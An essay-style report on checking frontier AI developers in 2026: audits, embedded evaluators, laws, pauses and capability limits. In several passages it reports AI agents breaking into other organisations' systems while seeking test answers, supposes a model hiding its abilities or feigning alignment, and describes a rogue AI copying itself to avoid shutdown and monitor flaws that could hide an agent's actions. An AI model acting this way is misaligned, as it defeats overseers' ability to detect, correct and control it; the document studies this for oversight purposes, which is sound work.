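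This is consistent with Vermeer's more hopeful work with Heitzenrater. Safeguards installed beforehand can delay or expose an AI, but a government that waits until the AI has spread has only bad options. The agreement between these studies is less independent than it may appear, because Vermeer worked on all of them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. At first, the advisers favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. According to RAND's full report, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible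 once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted faster ways to identify an attacker, tougher infrastructure and a plan written in advance. The exercise provides evidence about how people make decisions under confusion, but it cannot show what a real AI could do because RAND wrote the AI's part.

### What present systems show

Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so shutting down one centre would not stop them. But their developers put them there and can switch them off. To avoid being shut down, a rogue AI would have to copy itself to other computers without their owners' knowledge, and the largest models need specialised chips that most computers lack. The need for these chips is an obstacle for now, though smaller models keep getting more capable.

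The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's agents found openings that the company had not foreseen, as the pessimists would expect of a far more capable AI. The agents also left traces for weeks, which fits the many-steps argument, but people misread the early traces.

Nobody can use these cases to calculate a superintelligence's chance of being detected. The agents were looking for test answers and had no long campaign to conceal. The record also contains only discovered incidents, so it overstates how often people catch misbehaving models. The limits of today's models are little help either, since AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated network.

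Researchers can measure how these quantities change as models improve. They could give successive models the same long, forbidden task in a sealed network, tell them to avoid notice, and record how many steps each completes before the defenders detect it and how long they then take to stop it. If the chance of detection per step fell from 10% to 1% over a few generations, the optimists' 12% would become 82%, and researchers would have learned this from systems they could still switch off. A model hiding its abilities could spoil the measurement by getting caught on purpose.

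## Checking a developer's assurances from outside

Most of the evidence about a frontier model comes from the company that hopes to sell it. The company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it loses money if it reports that the model is too dangerous to release. Its assurance that the model is safe may be true, but it is weak evidence, because a company with an unsafe model would probably give a similar one.

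Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that developers declare 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones to be safe. A developer's declaration then raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 55%. If an outside assessor would approve 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, its approval raises the probability to 82%. Most of that gain disappears if the developer can commission several assessments and publish only a favourable one. With five such assessors making independent errors, an unsafe model has a 67% chance of at least one approval, so a published approval raises the probability of safety to just 60%.

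### What an outside check needs

Anthropic sets four conditions for outside evaluators of frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They must be financially and operationally independent of the developer. They need access to the model and to information about how the developer trained it and how its safeguards work. They must also be free to publish what they find.

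It is hard for a reviewer to stay independent when the company under review pays it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its assessments. But according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the companies give it access and free use of models, which they could withdraw.

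Expertise is also scarce. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. An assessor who relies on AI this way may share blind spots with the system under review.

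Anthropic's list does not give its evaluators the power to stop a release. The company compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank supervisor can order a bank to change its conduct, while Anthropic's evaluators can only publish their findings.

### Tests, institutes and embedded evaluators

In a commissioned test, an outside group examines a model shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and those it arranged for GPT-5 covered deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks. The testers apply their own methods, but the developer decides who gets access, when, and to which version. METR has tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can do this when a model's weights are public, but they still cannot see how the developer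 trained it.

Government institutes such as AISI don't depend on developers for money, but they usually need a developer's consent to test its models, which leaves them with little power over it. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Anthropic had let AISI test the earlier Mythos 5, although that model was also restricted to selected American organisations.

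An **embedded evaluator** works inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it, since the prototype behind most of the attack was never going to reach a release test.

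A full audit goes further than an embedded evaluation, because the auditor checks the company's claims and conduct against a standard and takes responsibility for the conclusion. An embedded evaluator may examine only one training run, even with excellent access.

### How much an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far to trust an audit. The table paraphrases their example conclusions. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

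| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need expert prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own capability tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas; long-running concealment |
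| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Auditors can see every major training run, and computing records reveal no hidden run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

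At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on the company's statements for everything except the model's test results. At AAL-2, the auditor reads the unredacted safety case, interviews staff, and confirms that customers are getting the model it examined. This last check would resolve one of the doubts about mathematical proofs. At AAL-3, the auditor has authority to look into any area, and funding must come from someone other than the company.

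An auditor can confirm facts on which a safety case depends, such as the number of training runs, but none of the example audit conclusions is that a model is safe. An honest company may still be wrong about its model. In the safety case for GPT-6 Cyber, even an AAL-4 audit would not reduce the uncertainty about the chance that an intrusion kills more than 50 people.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They also want every conclusion to be published with its assumptions and to lapse when one of those assumptions fails, because a new version of a model can make an audit obsolete within days. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could expect more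 work under this plan. A sceptic can still use the levels to ask which one a developer's "independent assessment" reached.

### Inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 15 October six staff from the AI evaluator METR received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

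Infobae reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has these terms. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

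In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research.

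On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is rough, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

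Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish acknowledged that the company "redacted a lot", and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to copy it. His reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR. An auditor with a stronger mandate could show the evidence to a regulator. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatic acceleration", but METR had no power to make the company respond.

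### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

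On 16 November the company announced a larger programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The four assessors have quite different jobs:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims about subversion, and plans two public reports.
- **METR** is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and sets its own priorities within that run.
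- **Transluce**, a research laboratory, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It describes the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor training and correct faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of the access Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee might well stay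 silent. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

thezvi points out that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and that Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

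The terms have improved in one respect since the summer, because Apollo can now publish how OpenAI's restrictions limited its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Disclosing these gaps makes a report much better evidence than if it only looked complete.

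By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the OpenAI pilots have the depth of AAL-2 in a few places but the narrow scope of AAL-1. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to an AAL-2 assessment. Neither company has accepted AAL-3, under which it could not put any subject off limits.

### What the law demands

Developers grant all this access voluntarily, so the law matters when one refuses. The law can require a document, a test or a result. A requirement to produce documents is the easiest to enforce, but a required result, such as a risk below a stated level, would protect the public most directly.

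| Law | What the developer must do | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents | Documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Documents |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 | Undergo an annual audit | A test of the developer |
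| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Evaluate and red-team the most capable general-purpose models; assess and reduce their gravest risks; report serious incidents | Tests, and a result in general terms |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Write a framework and a report on each model; usually bring in outside evaluators; go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Documents, tests and a result that the developer largely defines |

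California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer must also disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it may say it used none. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor replaced that ban with something close to California's approach.

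California took up AI auditing again in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither version would have required developers to seek an audit.

European law goes furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply, but the code lets them skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators. OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to answer both the European code and SB 53. A document like this can meet many of the requirements in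 both jurisdictions even if nobody outside the company has tested its contents.

### Voluntary commitments and a planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers each company is to have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

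Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or test method, so each company can choose its own. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside assessor is to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", but a control can operate as intended and still be too weak for the model. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping the commitment to outside assessment.

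A standards body could supply the common method. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests would become compulsory once the method had proved itself. Companies would pay for the body, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board.

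According to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with the other two companies. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its planned name. FINRA has power over brokers because American law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to join it. Until a similar law covers AI, a developer that dislikes a result can leave the body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that could block unsafe models.

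The companies also want a say in how others assess them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that include time for a developer to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, which a criminal could exploit if it were published before it was fixed, but less so for a finding that a safety case is unsound.

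### Would audits protect the largest companies?

Audits burden small companies more than large ones because the cost of an audit is fixed. The cheapest audit Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000, which is 15% of a start-up's $2 million budget but only 0.003% of a $10 billion budget. Large companies could also write standards around their own methods. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige, so a rival that could not afford the tests might lose customers even if its model was safer.

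A small company can publish a dangerous model, so it would be better to base the duty to be audited on what a model can do than on the developer's size. The usual approach is to exempt small developers, as Hassabis would and SB 53 partly does, but an exemption based on revenue would miss such a model. Small developers whose models are capable enough to require an audit should get a subsidy for it. Most start-ups would face no audit, since they build on other companies' models or make much weaker ones. Outsiders need a majority on the board that writes the rules, and a public authority should approve the standards, because three companies that design their own audit will find it hard to persuade anyone else that it is strict enough.

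### When a promise fails

If an AI system injures someone despite the developer's assurances, the victim can sue. In most American negligence cases, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A published safety framework can help as evidence of what the developer thought reasonable. Causation is harder to prove, especially when a criminal used the model or the victim cannot tell which model an attacker used. A state can also sue, as California has sued OpenAI. But a court can act only on what has happened or is about to happen.

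Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

but the most the developer can expect to pay is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

After a catastrophe, the victims would recover at most 5% of their losses from the developer, and a court could do nothing for those who had died. If the developer considered only its own money, it would therefore refuse to spend more than $50 million on a precaution worth $1 billion to everyone else.

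Insurance can pay for damage that exceeds a developer's assets, and an insurer that charges careless companies more also rewards good practice. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and they avoid risks that could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, a US supplier of standard policy wording began offering insurers clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to insist on explicit cover when they buy frontier AI. Otherwise, a developer and its customers may each assume that the other is insured.

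Even compulsory insurance can be too small, as it was for the Fukushima nuclear plant. Japan required the plant's owner to hold 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation after the 2011 accident passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the company survived because the state financed the payments. A government could do the same for an AI developer, but the public would then bear the risk without having agreed to it.

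The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. If an intrusion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, a court could order the developer to pay $1 billion while it still had the money. This would give developers a reason to prevent near misses, but a jury would have to accept a probability that nobody can measure.

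### Rules and safety culture

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw safety reports on 12 major launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay quoted by thezvi. Robinson thinks AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" to a company's culture. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he knew of no colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to run like busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to disaster. Before anyone builds more capable models, he also wants new science to ensure that they will behave well when unobserved.

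Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of the criticism was "substantial and correct". In his view, practices that worked for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. He did not announce a change in company policy, but it is telling that a colleague defending the organisation's past accepted the main point.

The Hugging Face breach supports Robinson's argument. OpenAI already had alerts, and its staff misjudged them, so a rule requiring alerts would have changed nothing. Rules are still worth having, because a careful employee is more likely to stop a run if she can point to a rule. Aviation's safety culture developed alongside compulsory accident investigations and inspectors who could ground an airliner.

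Outsiders can also examine a developer's culture, although tests can't measure it. Brundage and colleagues include it in an AAL-3 audit, where the auditor reviews major decisions as managers make them and can interview anyone relevant. Such an auditor could find out how often staff asked to stop a training run, how often they succeeded, and what happened to their careers afterwards. At OpenAI, assessors would find this difficult because their access to employees is restricted. The company also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whatever the merits of that decision, other employees will remember it when an assessor asks them about problems at the company.

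## Deciding whether to train, release, wait or stop

Outside checks make a developer's evidence easier to trust, but they rarely make it complete. Somebody still has to decide whether to start the next training run, release the finished model, wait for better evidence or abandon the project. Waiting has drawbacks too, because rivals carry on and nobody benefits from the model in the meantime.

### The precautionary principle

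The **precautionary principle** is a family of rules for acting before the science is settled. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A developer could follow this rule and still release a risky model, provided it didn't use the lack of proof as an excuse to skip cost-effective safeguards. OpenAI went somewhat further with GPT-6 Astra, taking precautions because it could not rule out the Critical level.

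The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. A group of scientists and campaigners took this position in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The strictest versions forbid an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe, which amounts to a ban on frontier models because nobody can yet prove that one is safe.

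The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option. Withholding GPT-6 Cyber would have left flaws in Firefox and Linux for criminals to find with other tools, so a rule against unproven risks would forbid withholding the model as well as releasing it. Supporters can reply that the principle should cover only catastrophes, and Sunstein accepts special caution where harm is irreversible. But the principle includes no threshold for how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a developer may go ahead.

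### Putting a price on irreversible harm

A developer can choose between these options by calculating the expected value of each, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend six months testing and repairing it first. The figures in this example are hypothetical and count everyone's gains and losses, not just the developer's.

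| | Release now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Repairable damage of $50 billion | 10% chance, so −$5 billion | 5% chance, so −$2.5 billion |
| **Total so far** | **$35 billion** | **$17.5 billion** |
| Irreversible catastrophe, priced at $40 trillion | 1 in 1,000, so −$40 billion | 1 in 4,000, so −$10 billion |
| **Final total** | **−$5 billion** | **$7.5 billion** |

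The cost of the catastrophe is equivalent to 4 million deaths valued at $10 million each. Without the catastrophe, releasing now scores twice as high as waiting, but with it, releasing now scores below zero, which is the score for never releasing the model.

The best choice depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If six months of work always removes three-quarters of the catastrophic risk, waiting is better than releasing now when that risk starts above about 1 in 1,700. A manager who believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 should release now, and one who believes it is 1 in 1,000 should wait, though both may have read the same test results. The choice also depends on how the developer uses the time. If six months of waiting reduced neither risk, it would score −$25 billion, and stopping would be the best choice.

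Expected value is hard to apply to extinction because there is no agreed value for the loss. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs every benefit, and the calculation amounts to the strong precautionary principle. Calculating expected value is still useful because it shows which assumption determines the decision.

### Commitments made in advance

An **if-then commitment** avoids some of this by deciding the response before the evidence arrives. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the developer must have certain safeguards or delay. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such commitments even though many are vague and poorly justified. He compares them to the rough first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as people use it.

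Karnofsky argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. A nuclear risk assessment covers a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, and a drug trial measures effects chosen beforehand. AI might do harm in far more ways, and the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so there are no cases to count. He thinks it unattractive and unrealistic either to halt AI development for decades or to leave it unregulated for that long. He therefore wants critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they leave open.

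Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did fairly well in an early test. *El dilema de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that in February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If Anthropic couldn't add them at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The policy changed what the company did, but waiting about a week was a small sacrifice.

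### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The 2023 version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

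Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might not be able to meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

Some arithmetic shows when the main reason holds. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe depends on who first builds a certain very capable system, and is 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. If the careful developer has a 60% chance of being first, the overall risk is

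0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.

If the careful developer gives up, the risk rises to 5%. Suppose instead that it pauses long enough to halve its own risk to 0.5%. If the pause reduces its chance of being first to 55%, the overall risk falls slightly, from 2.6% to about 2.5%, but if its chance drops to 50%, the overall risk rises to 2.75%. If every developer paused and halved its risk, their chances of being first would not change and the overall risk would be 1.3%. Anthropic's reason is therefore a good one for not stopping permanently, but a much weaker one for not pausing briefly. It also depends on Anthropic being the careful developer, and its rivals presumably believe the same about themselves.

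Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when a company has much to lose by pausing, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise as that moment approached. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when anyone would raise the alarm. Karnofsky's criteria do not settle the dispute. Anthropic had revised its policy in light of experience, as he recommended, but the number of revisions does not show whether they made the promise stronger or weaker. A company could keep the benefits of early practice by allowing itself to tighten a commitment at any time but to loosen one only after public notice and an outside review.

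### What restraint cost in 2026

Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Within six months OpenAI had begun a series of them.

| Decision | What the developer held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
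| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first phase of training, of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI made its decisions after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems or its tests had shown misconduct. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The company also gave up whatever a finished GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned. It has since built GPT-6.2 Astra, so it lost the use of one version but kept its place at the frontier.

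Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of a frontier model and paused general releases of new frontier models. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that the company moved some technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move another 100.

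Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

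One reason to be less impressed is that both companies went on releasing frontier models during the autumn, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian article that draws on CNBC. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, shortly before announcing its pause. Some commentators suspected that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this is true, but an embedded evaluator with access to the training plans could.

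In every case, the company that made the decision would also bear the cost, and it could legally have decided otherwise. None of these pauses lasted long enough to show that a developer would stop for a year.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 both companies proposed ways to make restraint general. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile column, summarises what each would require:

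1. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
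3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. This would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

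The fifth principle is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, because the government would not have to show that harm was imminent. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let a developer escape liability by showing that it had complied.

The waiting period, the newest idea, would give people time to study a new model before it helps design the next one. It addresses **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI models build their own successors, each better at the job than the last. Amodei says today's models cannot do this without people but may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models, except for safety work.

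How much a wait slows progress depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose a team needs 120 days to build the next generation with its old model, and keeps working with that model during the wait. The table gives the total days.

| With the new model, the team works | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| Ten times as fast | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

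A 14-day wait hardly matters when the new model only doubles the pace of development, which is about the speed-up METR found at Anthropic over the past year. A 90-day wait matters most when progress would otherwise be fastest, as it should. But the table covers only one generation. Once the faster model's wait is over, the team can use it to develop later generations during its successors' waits, so development still speeds up.

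Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay preceding this one, argued for slowing down so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Waits of 60 to 90 days would take many model generations to add up to that, so most of the extra time would have to come from the fifth principle, for which he has not yet proposed any thresholds.

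In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. He expects a reluctant company to write a risk assessment that satisfies the law without informing anyone. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a framework for California's SB 53 alongside its main policy.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

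OpenAI's essay, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model. In his own post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called this a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

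The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this prediction is the source of a model's general ability, and that later training mostly draws the ability out. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on text and code held back from training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores at which new abilities appeared:

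| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Make large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Unknown, as models are only now reaching this range |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.0 at the bottom of the table. The difference looks small beside the change in what the models could do. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises in the new range and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also warns that AI could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. He therefore wants developers to commit to stopping at an agreed limit until they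 reach a specific milestone, such as replacing the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki's caveats include the two already mentioned, that developers' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Mint's *Explained* sets out two more: perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is unpredictable for any model. As scores approach that limit, a smaller improvement may mean a larger jump in intelligence.

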